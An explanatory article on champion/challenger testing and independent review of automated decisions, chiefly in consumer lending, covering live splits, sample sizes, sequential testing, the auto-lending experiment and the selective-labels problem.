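# Champion/challenger testing and independent review of automated business decisions

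## What the two practices are and where they come from

Businesses use champion/challenger testing and independent review to check decisions made by computer models. In champion/challenger testing, a business runs a rival model on some of its cases and compares the results with those of the current model. In independent review, people who did not build the model take a sample of its decisions and work through each case again. Both are long established in consumer lending. Champion/challenger testing has since spread to fraud detection, insurance claims, online retail and, most recently, AI systems that process business documents.

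An automated decision is one that a model or fixed rule makes about a particular case and that takes effect before any person has looked at it. For example, a card issuer's system may grant a credit line because the applicant's score clears a cut-off, an insurer's system may pay a small windscreen claim within minutes, or a customer-service model may refuse a refund. According to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, most large retail credit operations let the system approve high scores and reject low ones, and pass borderline cases to human underwriters.

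The champion is the model or decision rule now used for most cases, and a challenger is an alternative that the business tests against it. *Adaptive Control*, a short explainer from the credit-scoring company FICO, describes challengers that might use different business rules, a different risk model, or a more aggressive approach to keeping customers. For example, an insurer whose champion pays windscreen claims of up to $500 without inspection might test a challenger that pays up to $800.

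To tell which did better, the business needs to know what later happened in each case, such as whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, whether the claim turned out to be fraudulent, or whether the customer wrote in again about the same problem. The line between good and bad outcomes is partly conventional. *Time will tell*, a survey by Thomas, Ho and Scherer of how lenders score existing customers, gives 12 months as the usual waiting period and commonly defines a "bad" customer as one who is 90 days overdue at the end of it. Customers between 30 and 90 days overdue may count as neither good nor bad, in which case analysts leave them out when they build the scoring model.

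People cannot recheck every decision a model makes, so independent review starts with a review sample, the decisions a business picks for people to re-examine. If a retailer's model answered 8,000 refund requests last week, two employees might read 100 of them, along with each customer's messages and order history.

Some errors go unnoticed in such a reading. An opaque error is one that can't be seen from the model's output and the case file, or from the measures the business tracks. Suppose a claims model offers slightly less for the same water damage to people who are unlikely to complain. Each offer is within the range a human adjuster would accept, so an adjuster who reads the files finds nothing to object to. The insurer's figures for cost per claim and for complaints also look healthy, so the manager who reads them each month sees no problem.

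### From credit scoring to AI systems

Testing one decision rule against another requires explicit rules, and before the late 1950s lenders mostly had none. *Fair, Isaac and Company*, Cohen's history of the firm, describes credit analysts who followed their own judgment and took days or weeks to decide on a request. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in 1956 and introduced its first scoring system in 1958. By 1972 lenders could process applications automatically from start to finish. In 1978 the company released tools for behaviour scoring, which rates existing customers by how they have used and repaid their accounts. However, Thomas and colleagues date an earlier behavioural system, made for the retailer Montgomery Ward, to the late 1960s.

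A lender repeatedly makes decisions about an existing account, such as whether to raise the limit, whether to let a purchase through, and how soon to phone someone who has missed a payment. These decisions suit experiments because the lender often learns within months whether the customer paid. The OCC gives the example of a collections routine in which the bank sends computer-generated notices for 30 days, then has collectors phone every five days. A challenger might have them start phoning on the tenth day. Thomas and colleagues describe a test in which the lender splits its customers at random, keeps the existing policy for the majority and tries the new one on a much smaller group until it is clear which works better. A live split is the random assignment of real cases, some to be decided by the champion and the rest by the challenger.

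Software that assigned strategies to accounts and let a lender try alternatives on a few of them was called adaptive control. Fair, Isaac's version, TRIAD, was launched in the mid-1980s, according to FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*. American Banker's *Fair Isaac Sells Triad System to Sumitomo* reports that TRIAD was first used in Europe and the United States in 1985, and that 120 companies were applying it to 275 million accounts a month by the time of the article. In CU Times' *Navy Federal Depends on TRIAD to Help Automate Human Decisions* (2007), a director at Fair Isaac said that TRIAD had about 300 users, which together had about 65% of the world's credit card accounts.

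These figures come largely from the vendor, and they count installations and accounts. A bank can own the software for years without running a serious challenger in it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, provides some outside support. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its examination manual, reports that many large banks used TRIAD or a similar system, and that smaller banks may lack the capital or infrastructure for one.

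FICO distinguishes champion/challenger testing from the A/B tests used for website button colours and emails. An A/B test usually splits traffic evenly, while a challenger typically receives less than 10% of it, so that a bad challenger harms few accounts. A live champion/challenger split and an A/B test both assign cases at random, so they differ more in stakes than in logic.

Automated decisions had meanwhile moved beyond lending. FICO (2026) dates Falcon, a neural-network system for detecting payment card fraud, to 1992. The company says champion/challenger testing is now used in fraud management, in insurers' claims rules and pricing, and in online retailers' prices and recommendations, but it does not give figures for how common any of these uses is.

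Recent designs differ in whether a person or the system replaces the champion. *PDx* (2025), a system for digital lending, tests the current champion against new and older challengers every month, using the most recent past cases available. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, the system notifies designated bank officers when a challenger consistently does better, and they review the results and promote it. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) applies the scheme to AI systems in companies and automates promotion. A new version takes perhaps 10% of live traffic while the current one serves the rest. If the new version's measured quality holds or improves, all traffic moves to it, and if quality falls, the system automatically restores the old version. Quality is measured by continuously scoring the outputs, rather than by repayment as in lending, so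 results come much faster but depend on how good the scoring is.

A test may also end without a winner. When a lender gains access to a new source of data, a challenger that uses it has few cases to train on and may at first perform worse than a champion trained on years of records. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the lender three options: switch to the challenger, discard it, or keep collecting data and decide later. In the paper's credit-scoring study, a rule that acted on each early estimate as it arrived could discard promising challengers too soon. But the lender must pay for data and retraining while it waits, and a challenger that improves slowly may not be worth further testing even if it would eventually outperform the champion.

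### Inspection, audit and validation

Independent review has separate origins, many of them older than computers. In factory quality inspection, an inspector who did not make the goods examines some items from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the results. Bank examiners apply the same reasoning to loans. Under the OCC's *Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, examiners reviewing small community banks test a limited number of transactions to judge how well the bank complies with fair-lending law.

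Banks' own staff also do this work. The 1996 edition of the OCC's *Credit Card Lending* lists audit and loan review among the control systems that a card lender's management should establish. In the 2021 edition, the OCC expects the audit programme to cover every stage of an account, from marketing to collection, and to test regularly whether underwriting follows the bank's policy and the law.

When underwriters made the decisions, a reviewer who read a loan file was checking a person's judgment. Scoring added the risk that the model itself could be wrong. The FDIC describes a model that wrongly rates applicants with a certain score as acceptable risks, so the bank lends to all of them and ends up with a sizable portfolio of accounts far riskier than it expected. Each file in that portfolio could look regular, because the applicant's score did clear the cut-off.

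Model validation addresses this gap. Validators examine the model itself, including whether the bank uses it for its intended purpose and whether borrowers perform as it predicted. Bank supervisors expect "effective challenge", their term for critical review by objective experts with the competence, independence and standing to bring about changes. Independent review of automated decisions draws on validation, in which reviewers are separate from the model's builders, and on audit and loan review, in which reviewers examine individual files.

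### One application, decided, compared and reviewed

A hypothetical lender uses both checks and receives 50,000 loan applications a month. Its champion approves 30,000 and declines 20,000. Of the approved loans, 1,500 (5%) default within twelve months and 28,500 do not.

One of the applications comes from a self-employed electrician who wants $6,000 towards a van. The champion estimates her chance of default at 8%. The lender's cut-off is 10%, so the champion approves the loan without any employee reading the application, and she receives the money the same afternoon.

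That month the lender is running a live split, in which a random draw has sent 5,000 applications to a challenger and left 45,000, including hers, with the champion. The challenger also scores her application, but its score is only recorded, and the champion's decision takes effect. This is called shadow running. The challenger's estimate for the electrician is 12%, above the cut-off, so hers is a disagreement case, meaning that the two models would decide it differently. If the draw had sent her application to the challenger, the lender would have turned her down and would never have learned whether she would repay.

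Twelve months later the electrician is up to date with her payments, so her loan is counted as repaid in the champion's total without anyone opening her file. If the champion approved its usual 60% of applicants and they defaulted at the usual rate, its side of the split has 27,000 loans and 1,350 defaults. The same rates would give the challenger 3,000 loans and 150 defaults. The lender checks whether the challenger's actual number of defaults is far enough below 150 that luck is an unlikely explanation, and whether the challenger had fewer defaults only because it approved fewer people.

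A reviewer had already opened her application two weeks after the decision, when it came up in a review sample of 300. The reviewer, who had no part in building either model, read the form, the credit report and three months of bank statements, and noticed that the lender's system had counted a one-off insurance payout of $4,000 as regular income. Without the payout, her monthly payments would take a larger share of her income than the lender's policy allows, so the reviewer marked the approval as wrong.

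### What each check is for

The electrician's loan counts as a success in the comparison because she repaid it, and as an error in the review because her income was too low when she applied. Both results are correct. A lender uses the comparison to learn which of two models gives better measured results over thousands of cases, and the review to learn whether particular decisions were right, given its rules and the facts it had at the time.

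A sound approval can also end in default. A lender that approves loans at an average risk of 5% accepts that about one in twenty will default. If a borrower with a steady salary and a clean record loses his job four months later and stops paying, a reviewer who reads his file may find nothing wrong with the approval, but the loan still counts against the champion. Many of the 1,500 defaults a month will be of this kind, so the lender cannot work out from their number alone how many bad decisions its model makes.

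After a champion/challenger comparison, the lender can replace the champion, keep it or continue testing. After an independent review, it can correct the electrician's record, look for other applications whose income figure includes one-off payments, and fix the step that adds up the income.

Neither check shows by itself why a model decided as it did. Two models that work in quite different ways can produce the same default counts. The reviewer's theory about the insurance payout is plausible, but the champion may have approved the loan because of a long, clean credit history, regardless of the payout. To find out, someone would have to remove the payout from the data, run the application again and see whether the estimate crosses 10%. The OCC lists this opacity among the features of AI models that call for specific attention in a bank's risk management. A customer-service model built on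 a language model can give a written reason for refusing a refund, but the reviewer has to judge that reason too, because the model may have produced the refusal in some other way.

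## Running a live comparison between two decision models

A lender usually tests a challenger against its champion in four stages. It replays past cases through the challenger, runs the challenger in shadow on new cases, gives it a small share of live decisions, and then promotes or rejects it. A replay takes days and puts no customer at risk, so most weak challengers should fail there. The live split comes late because it is slow and because a bad challenger can harm real applicants.

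### Replay on past cases

For a replay, analysts take applications whose outcomes the lender already knows and have the challenger score them as if they had just arrived. The lender in the worked example could use the roughly 360,000 loans it made between one and two years ago, about 18,000 of which defaulted within twelve months. The challenger may use only information the lender had on the day of each application. Its builders must also have kept these loans out of its training data, because models do better on cases they were trained on than on new ones.

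The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which describes how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate every borrower's risk, so analysts also compare the number of defaults it predicted with the number that occurred.

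Some systems choose their champion only by replaying past cases. *PDx*, a digital-lending system, does not split live applications between models. Each month it retrains four types of model as challengers, each once on all the data so far and once on a moving window that drops the oldest loans. It then tests the champion and the challengers on the most recent loans with known outcomes, and the model that performs best becomes champion, subject to human oversight.

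The developers simulated this on past data from three lending markets. By the twelfth round, the AUC on US peer-to-peer loans was 0.701, compared with 0.679 for the original model left unchanged. On US small-business loans, it was 0.948 compared with 0.889. For Indian two-wheeler loans, the paper reports AUCs of 0.725 and 0.599 but a gain of 3.1%. These figures are inconsistent, so that result is best set aside.

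The argument for working this way is that models lose accuracy over time. In the same simulations, the AUC of the unchanged models fell by 4%, 7% and 16% after deployment, and in a live test that lasts more than a year, both models lose accuracy while the lender is comparing them. But *PDx* was compared with a model that nobody had updated, so much of its gain may come from retraining rather than from the monthly contest. Its selection algorithm also sets no minimum margin, so a challenger can win on a difference no larger than chance would produce. When a lender defines default over twelve months, even the newest usable "recent" loan is a year old.

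A better replay score may also fail to produce better business results. Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, described what the online travel agent Booking.com had learned from about 150 models. They paired models that had already proved their value in a randomised trial with newer models meant to improve on them. For each pair, they plotted the newer model's gain on past data against the change in a business measure, such as the share of visitors who book, in a new randomised trial. Motohashi (2019), whose slides *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* include part of the paper, reads the chart as showing no correlation. Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez call offline performance "just a health check".

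A blog summary of the paper *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) lists possible reasons why a better model may not improve business results. There may be no more business value to gain. The old and new models may agree on nearly every case, so few customers notice a change. A model may increase clicks without increasing bookings. Customers may also find very accurate predictions unsettling.

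This evidence is limited because a new model presumably reached a trial only if it had done reasonably well on past data, and a relationship that holds across good and bad models can disappear when only the good ones are compared. A lender can therefore still use replay to reject a poor challenger. Lenders are also less affected by the mismatch between what a model predicts and what the business wants, as when clicks do not become bookings. They predict default, which is a large part of the cost they want to reduce.

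Pinterest's engineers had a similar experience with models that predict whether someone who sees an advertisement will then take an action such as buying. According to daily.dev's *Bridging the Gap*, a summary of their account, new models cut prediction error by 20–45% on past data but had neutral or negative results in live tests. One cause was that the live system lacked some of the information in the training records. Another, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Bridging the Gap* (2026), was that the live system mixed different versions of its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent queries and items), which harmed the more complex models most. Pinterest now tests every new type of model for sensitivity to such mismatches before release.

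### Shadow running

Shadow running is the lender's first chance to find faults like Pinterest's, because the challenger now depends on the live data feeds. Staff can check whether any inputs are missing, whether the scores are distributed as they were in the replay, and how long each decision takes. Speed can matter commercially. *150 successful machine learning models* reports that when Booking.com deliberately slowed its site in an experiment, an increase of about 30% in response time reduced conversion by about 0.5%.

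The lender also learns how often the two models disagree. Suppose that, of the month's 50,000 applications, the champion approves 30,000 and the challenger would approve 29,000, with 27,500 in common. The champion alone approves 2,500 and the challenger alone would approve 1,500, so they disagree on 4,000 applications, or 8% of the total. An experienced underwriter can read a few dozen of these and may spot an obvious fault, such as the challenger declining everyone who has recently moved house.

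Shadow running cannot show what the results of the challenger's decisions would have been. In a year, the lender will find out how the 2,500 borrowers approved only by the champion have done, but it never lends to the 1,500 whom only the challenger would approve. If the challenger also sets interest rates, the lender cannot tell who would have accepted the challenger's recorded offers.

### The live split

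Random assignment matters in a live split because applicants differ in ways the lender has not recorded. If the challenger received all the applications from one region, a factory closure there could raise its defaults no matter how good its decisions were. Random assignment evens out such differences except for chance variation, which statistical tests take into account.

Random assignment can go wrong, so the lender should check it before looking at any outcomes. If each of 50,000 monthly applications has a 10% chance of going to the challenger, the challenger should receive about 5,000, and in most months the count will be within 130 of that. A count of 5,300 would point to a software fault. The two groups should also have similar incomes, credit scores and application dates, because these were fixed before either model made a decision.

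The lender must choose whether to randomly assign applications or customers to the two models. If it assigns each application separately, an applicant whom the champion declines may apply again the next day for a slightly smaller loan and get the challenger. Any loan she receives will then count towards the challenger's results, even though the champion had already declined her. Assigning each customer once and keeping that assignment for later applications avoids this. The analysis should then also treat each customer as one unit, since two loans to the same person tend to go bad together and provide less information than loans to two different people.

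The lender next chooses the main measure, the one result that decides the test. The default rate among approved loans can mislead, because a model can lower it by approving fewer people. Suppose each repaid loan earns $600 and each default costs $3,000. From 5,000 applications, the champion approves 3,000 loans, of which 150 default, for a profit of $1,260,000, or $252 per application. A stricter challenger approves 2,500, of which 100 default. Its default rate is 4% rather than 5%, but its profit is only $1,140,000, or $228 per application. The lender can use profit per application as its main measure, or it can set the challenger's cut-off so that it also approves 60% of applicants and then compare default rates. The calculations below assume that both models approve 60% and that the main measure is the default rate.

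A challenger can win on the main measure and make others worse, so the lender also sets a margin for how much each of those other measures may worsen. They might include the approval rate, complaints, decision time, and the difference in approval rates between groups that the law protects. The lender should be able to rule out that a measure has worsened by more than its margin. Finding no statistically significant change is not enough, because a small test can miss a large one. After five months of a 90/10 split, about 25,000 applications will have gone to the challenger, and the lender will know the difference in approval rates between the two models to within about 0.6 of a percentage point, so it can hold the challenger to a margin of one point.

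The lender should write this down as a promotion rule before the first case enters the split. The rule might be to promote the challenger if its twelve-month default rate is lower at the 5% significance level, its approval rate is no more than one percentage point lower, and complaints per thousand applicants have risen by no more than a tenth. Without such a rule, the challenger's supporters can search the results for a measure on which it happened to win. If two equally good models are compared on ten unrelated measures, there is about a 40% chance that at least one measure will show a significant difference.

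Booking.com focused its comparisons on cases where the two models disagreed, with the current model as the baseline. Motohashi gives an example in which the current model is right 80% of the time, and a new one corrects half of its errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases. The two then disagree in only about 15% of cases, and the other 85% only add noise. If outcomes vary about as much in the disagreement cases as elsewhere, leaving out the rest means the test needs only about 15% as much traffic. This works well for collections letters or fraud alerts but is harder to use in lending, where a disagreement usually means that one of the models would decline the loan.

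### How many loans the test needs

The number of loans depends on how small a difference the lender wants to detect. For two proportions, the standard formula is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ k] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of approved loans the challenger needs, p₁ is the champion's default rate, p₂ is the challenger's, and k is the number of champion loans for each challenger loan. The value z₁ depends on the significance level, the risk the lender accepts of declaring a difference when there is none, and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test. The value z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

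Suppose the lender wants to detect a fall in defaults from 5.0% to 4.5%, which would prevent 150 defaults among each month's 30,000 loans. With a 90/10 split, k is 9. The first factor in the formula is 7.849, the bracket is 0.04825 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so the challenger needs about 15,100 loans. At 3,000 loans a month, that takes about five months. The outcome of the last loan is known twelve months later, so the result is available about seventeen months after the test starts.

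| Share of cases to the challenger | Challenger loans needed | Champion loans needed | Months of intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15,100 | 136,300 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 17,200 | 68,900 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 28,400 | 28,400 | 1.9 |

An even split is quickest, but for two months it exposes half of all new lending to a model that may be worse. It shortens the test by only three months out of seventeen, because the twelve-month wait stays the same. For a lender, this is a strong argument for the smaller share. An online retailer that learns within an hour whether a customer bought something has no such wait, so an even split cuts the length of its test by more than half.

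A test needs many more loans to detect a smaller difference. To detect a fall from 5.0% to 4.75%, a 90/10 split needs about 63,400 challenger loans, or 21 months of intake. If the test stops after one month, the challenger has only 3,000 loans, and the lender would have about a one in four chance of detecting a real fall to 4.5%.

If the challenger's loans really do default at 4.5%, going back to the champion for all new loans during the twelve-month wait would lead to about 1,800 defaults that the challenger would have avoided. The lender can reduce that number by continuing the split while it waits, which also adds to the evidence.

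### Looking early and shifting cases

The five months of loans reach their first anniversary one month after another, so the lender could test the results five times, each time with more data, and stop at the first significant difference. This would make a false finding more likely. If the two models are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. That chance rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced tests, each at the 5% level, and about 19% with ten.

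Sequential tests allow early looks without this inflation by requiring stronger evidence at each one. Under a rule that Stuart Pocock published in 1977, all five looks use the same stricter threshold, a gap of about 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. The test may then need up to 23% more loans to keep its power. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule that is very strict at first and relaxes later. With five looks, the threshold falls from about 4.6 standard errors at the first to about 2.04 at the last, and the maximum number of loans rises by only about 3%. A disastrous challenger would still fail early. If 240 of its first 3,000 loans defaulted instead of the expected 150, the gap would be about seven standard errors.

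Bandit allocation changes the split as results arrive. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The system might start with an even split and then send each model a share of cases equal to the current probability that it is the best. Fewer customers get a worse model during the test, and a business with six challengers can quickly stop sending cases to the weak ones. The method suits decisions with fast results, such as which reminder to send a customer who has left an order unfinished.

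The lender would gain little from a system that sends more applications to whichever model is performing better. All five months of applications will have been assigned before the first loan is a year old, so the system would have no one-year default results to guide the assignments. It could use an earlier sign, such as a missed first payment, but the model with fewer missed first payments may not be the one with fewer defaults.

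Changing each model's share of cases during the test also complicates the comparison. Suppose the two models are equally good, and defaults are 4% among loans made in the first month and 6% among those made in the second, because the economy has worsened. The challenger handles half of the cases in the first month and, after a lucky start, 90% in the second. Its overall default rate is 5.3% and the champion's is 4.3%, only because a larger share of the challenger's loans date from the second month. Comparing the models within each month removes this distortion, but the champion has few loans in the second month.

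### Promotion or rejection

When the test ends, the lender applies the decision rule it wrote at the start. A challenger that falls short may still be better than the champion, since a test with 80% power misses one in five real improvements of the size it was designed to detect. If the challenger wins, luck probably accounts for some of its measured advantage. In the 90/10 test, the observed gap must be about 0.35 percentage points to be significant, so a challenger with a true advantage of 0.2 points can win only if the test overstates that advantage.

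The lender can raise the winning model's share of cases in steps, to 25%, then 50%, then nearly all, and keep a few per cent with the old champion for a while. Without that group, the lender cannot tell whether a later rise in defaults comes from the new model or from changes in borrowers or the economy, such as a recession.

Giving the new model a larger share of traffic can also reveal problems that didn't show up at a small share, or rule out a suspected cause. Pinterest's engineers wondered whether their new model looked bad only because the systems around it had adapted to the old one. According to an extract of their account on enggist, they raised the new model's share of traffic from about 20% to about 70% to test this. Its predictions remained miscalibrated, so they looked for the cause elsewhere.

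### The auto-lending experiment

A US car-loan company ran a much larger live split, with human underwriters as the champion and an algorithm as the challenger. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, Management Science, 2025) found that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

The company buys loans from car dealers. When a customer wants credit, the dealer sends the application to several lenders, and each decides whether to bid and at what price. *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the paper, explains that the company launched its automated system at the end of 2012 and sent each application to the algorithm or to a human underwriter with equal probability. Neither dealers nor borrowers knew about the experiment. The algorithm was fairly simple, since the online appendix describes it as an equation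 with weights from a regression. According to the same appendix, the human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

The company randomly assigned about 2 million applications, and 140,000 of them led to a loan, according to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021. The abstract of the 2020 working paper refers to these 140,000 loans as randomly assigned applications.

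The headline percentages are relative changes. Human-underwritten loans earned 26.4% of the money invested in them, and the algorithm's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. About 23.5% of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, and the algorithm's default rate was 1.6 points lower. Defaults were common because these were subprime loans, made to borrowers with weak credit records. The algorithm also charged 0.44 percentage points more in annual interest. It made about as many loans as the human underwriters, so it did not get its better results by lending to fewer people.

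In the early draft, the researchers found no difference in defaults within the first 12 or 18 months. The algorithm's default rate was 6.9% lower at 24 months and 8.3% lower by 36 months. A company that judged the loans after a year, as the lender in the worked example does, would have seen no improvement in defaults. A bandit that relied on early defaults would have had no reason to shift cases to the algorithm.

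According to the published abstract, human underwriters and the algorithm performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, but the humans fell behind as loans became riskier. The appendix suggests that "similarly" slightly overstates how close they were. It divides borrowers into nine groups by credit score and by debt relative to income, and the algorithm's average profit was higher in all nine. Its lead was 5.3 points among borrowers with low scores and high debts, and 2.6 points among those with high scores and low debts. The appendix gives no margins of error for these averages, so some of the smaller leads may be due to chance.

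The human underwriters did especially badly on loans just below one of the company's limits. For high-risk borrowers, a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and a higher interest rate, which made the bid less likely to win. Human-underwritten loans clustered at 125%. In the 2021 slides, the algorithm's default rate at 36 months was about 8 percentage points lower than the humans' among loans just under the limit. The researchers suggest a conflict of interest, and the underwriters' pay supports this. Indarte (2021), in slides on the paper also titled *Rise of the Machines*, notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment linked to how their loans performed. An underwriter therefore had a reason to win the bid even when the loan was a poor one. The experiment compared an algorithm with people under a particular pay scheme, so a lender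 that pays its underwriters differently might see a smaller gap.

Indarte's main concern is that the researchers had data only on the loans the company made. Checking that applicants were assigned at random would mean comparing everyone sent to each side, including those who were turned down. She also wanted more detail on how the company carried out the assignment, and suggested checking whether application dates were balanced. The algorithm still leads by 2.4 points when the published paper's appendix adjusts for the day of the week and the day of the month, which is reassuring but does not replace a comparison of all the applicants.

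As managers grew more confident in the algorithm, they also sent it a larger share of loans towards the end of the period. This could have distorted a simple comparison of totals, so the researchers compared loans made in the same month.

Many loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers used a model of future defaults to estimate the remaining profit on those loans. Only about 18,900 loans had reached the end of their original term. Among these, the algorithm's lead in profit was 2.5 points, close to the overall figure, so the result does not depend on the estimates.

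It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. Indarte asks whether an algorithm would do as well in small-business lending, where a loan officer may know useful things about a borrower that are not in the file. She also asks whether the extra profit would last if competing lenders adopted similar algorithms. The experiment cannot settle the second question because it changed pricing at only one of the bidders.

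## Outcomes that are never observed

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot tell from its outcome data which refusals were wrong. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes, or labels, anyone can observe and record.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases him. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors give the definitive test only to patients they select.

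Fraud checks and insurance claims have the same problem. Suppose a bank's model blocks a $900 card payment to an airline. If the payment was genuine, the customer may phone to complain, or pay with another card and say nothing. Either way, the blocked payment never goes through, so no later fraud report can show whether the model was right. An insurer that refuses a storm-damage claim as ordinary wear may hear nothing more about it. Appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but people who appeal differ from people who give up.

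A lender eventually finds out about a wrong approval, because the borrower defaults and someone has to explain it, but nobody notices when the lender turns away an applicant who would have been profitable.

### The lender's two-by-two table

Suppose the champion and the challenger would each approve 30,000 of the month's 50,000 applications, but not all the same ones. The table shows what would happen if the lender made every loan that at least one model approves.

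| | Challenger approves | Challenger declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Champion approves** | 27,000 loans, 1,140 defaults (4.2%) | 3,000 loans, 360 defaults (12%) |
| **Champion declines** | 3,000 loans, 210 defaults (7%) | 17,000 applications, defaults unknown |

Of the champion's loans, 1,140 + 360 = 1,500 default, or 5.0%. Of the challenger's, 1,140 + 210 = 1,350 default, or 4.5%. Both totals include the same 1,140 defaults, so the difference of 150 comes entirely from the cases where the two disagree. In those cases, 12% of the champion's choices default, compared with 7% of the challenger's.

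By the sample-size formula given earlier, a lender needs about 540 observed loans of each kind to detect a gap of five percentage points, compared with 28,400 loans per model to detect a gap of half a point between the totals in an even split.

To use this, the lender has both models score every application during the live split, then analyses only the applications on which they disagree. In a 90/10 split, the challenger's side makes about 300 loans a month that the champion would have declined, and the champion's side makes about 2,700 that the challenger would have declined. With so many champion-only loans for comparison, about 240 challenger-only loans are enough. The lender can collect these in less than a month instead of five, although it still has to wait twelve months for the outcomes.

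The shortcut works because the two disagreement groups are the same size. If the challenger rejected 3,000 of the loans the champion approved and added only 2,000, the lender would also have to compare the profit on each group. With the earlier figures of $600 earned on a repaid loan and $3,000 lost on a default, a group of loans makes money if fewer than one in six default. Both disagreement groups have default rates below that, so the lender might do best to approve both, an option it would miss if it only checked which model performed better.

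However long the live split runs, the lender never learns whether the 17,000 applicants declined by both models would have repaid. Suppose 2,000 of them are recent immigrants with short credit histories, whom both models rate as risky, but only 6% would default. By declining them, the lender would give up about $768,000 a month in profit.

More data of the same kind would not show which model is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately extreme example. Outcomes are known for 25% of cases, half of them good and half bad, and nothing else recorded distinguishes one case from another. One model predicts a good outcome for everyone and the other predicts a bad outcome for everyone, so they do equally well on the known cases. The first model is far better if all the hidden outcomes are good, and the second is far better if they are all bad. Both possibilities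 produce the same records, no matter how many are collected.

### Approving some declined applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to lend to a small random share of the people the champion declines. If the lender approves 2% of its 20,000 monthly refusals, it makes 400 extra loans. If the 17,000 applicants both models decline would default at a rate of 25%, about 89 of the 400 loans will default. The lender will lose about $80,000 a month on these loans, compared with a monthly profit of $12.6 million on its ordinary loans. It will learn the default rate among declined applicants to within about four percentage points from one month's intake, and more precisely with each further month. It can also use these loans to assess any later challenger, because neither model chose them.

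This remedy requires little more than a properly random draw and full records of who was in it. Few lenders seem to have tried it and let researchers publish the results. One exception was Monedo, an online lender that made very small loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,967 applications that Monedo approved at random, including some that it would normally have rejected. Of these, 66% went bad, defined as at least three consecutive months of missed payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applications that Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way.

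The same study measured how badly a lender can misjudge a model by testing it only on accepted applicants. The AUC estimated that way typically differed from the true value, around 0.80, by about 0.12. Lenders often choose between models whose AUCs differ by 0.01 or 0.02. The error may well be smaller at a bank that approves most applicants, since the distortion shrank in the study's simulations as the acceptance rate rose.

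The main ethical objection is that the lender offers debt to people it expects to struggle to repay. A borrower who defaults may face collectors and a damaged credit record, and she did not agree to take part in an experiment. Two applicants with identical files can also get different answers because of a random draw. The lender can reduce the harm by making these loans smaller, or by drawing only from applicants just below the cut-off, but then it learns nothing about larger loans or about applicants far below the cut-off. Where the law requires lenders to check that a borrower can afford the loan, they must exclude anyone who fails the check from the draw. In fraud detection, much of the harm from a wrongly released payment falls on the cardholder or the shop.

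How many of these loans to make is partly an economic question. IBM Research (2021) presented a method that treats each exploratory approval as a cost now in exchange for better decisions later. It looks for the policy with the highest total reward, giving later rewards less weight. A lender that expects to replace its product next year should therefore explore less than one that expects to use the results for a decade.

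Choosing which outcomes to uncover may also help. In experiments on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Recovering the ones that mattered most to the estimate removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty caused by the missing outcomes, compared with 16% for a random choice. However, the method can't be used for applicants who never got a loan, because it relies on looking up outcomes that already exist. For declined applicants who borrowed elsewhere, a lender might buy the repayment records from a credit bureau.

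### Weighting the cases that are observed

Once a lender knows each applicant's chance of approval, it can let the observed loans stand in for the missing ones. Inverse-probability weighting counts each observed case by one divided by its chance of approval:

estimated default rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (yᵢ ÷ πᵢ)

Here N is the number of applicants, the sum runs over the loans the lender made, yᵢ is 1 if loan i defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid, and πᵢ is the chance the lender would approve an applicant like i. An approved applicant who had a one in four chance of approval counts four times, once for herself and three times for similar people the lender declined.

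In the example above, the champion's 30,000 ordinary loans each had a 100% chance of approval, so each counts once. The 400 random loans each had a 2% chance, so each counts 50 times. The weighted number of defaults is 1,500 + 89 × 50 = 5,950. Dividing this by the 50,000 applicants gives an estimated default rate of 11.9% if the lender approved everyone. Because each random loan that defaults adds 50 to the total, the estimate is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way.

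The method works only if every case has some chance of approval. With a fixed cut-off and no random approvals, an applicant below the cut-off has no chance, so no observed loan can represent her. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls the requirement that every case have some chance rarely reasonable for selective labels, because the cases that people find easiest to refuse never appear in the data.

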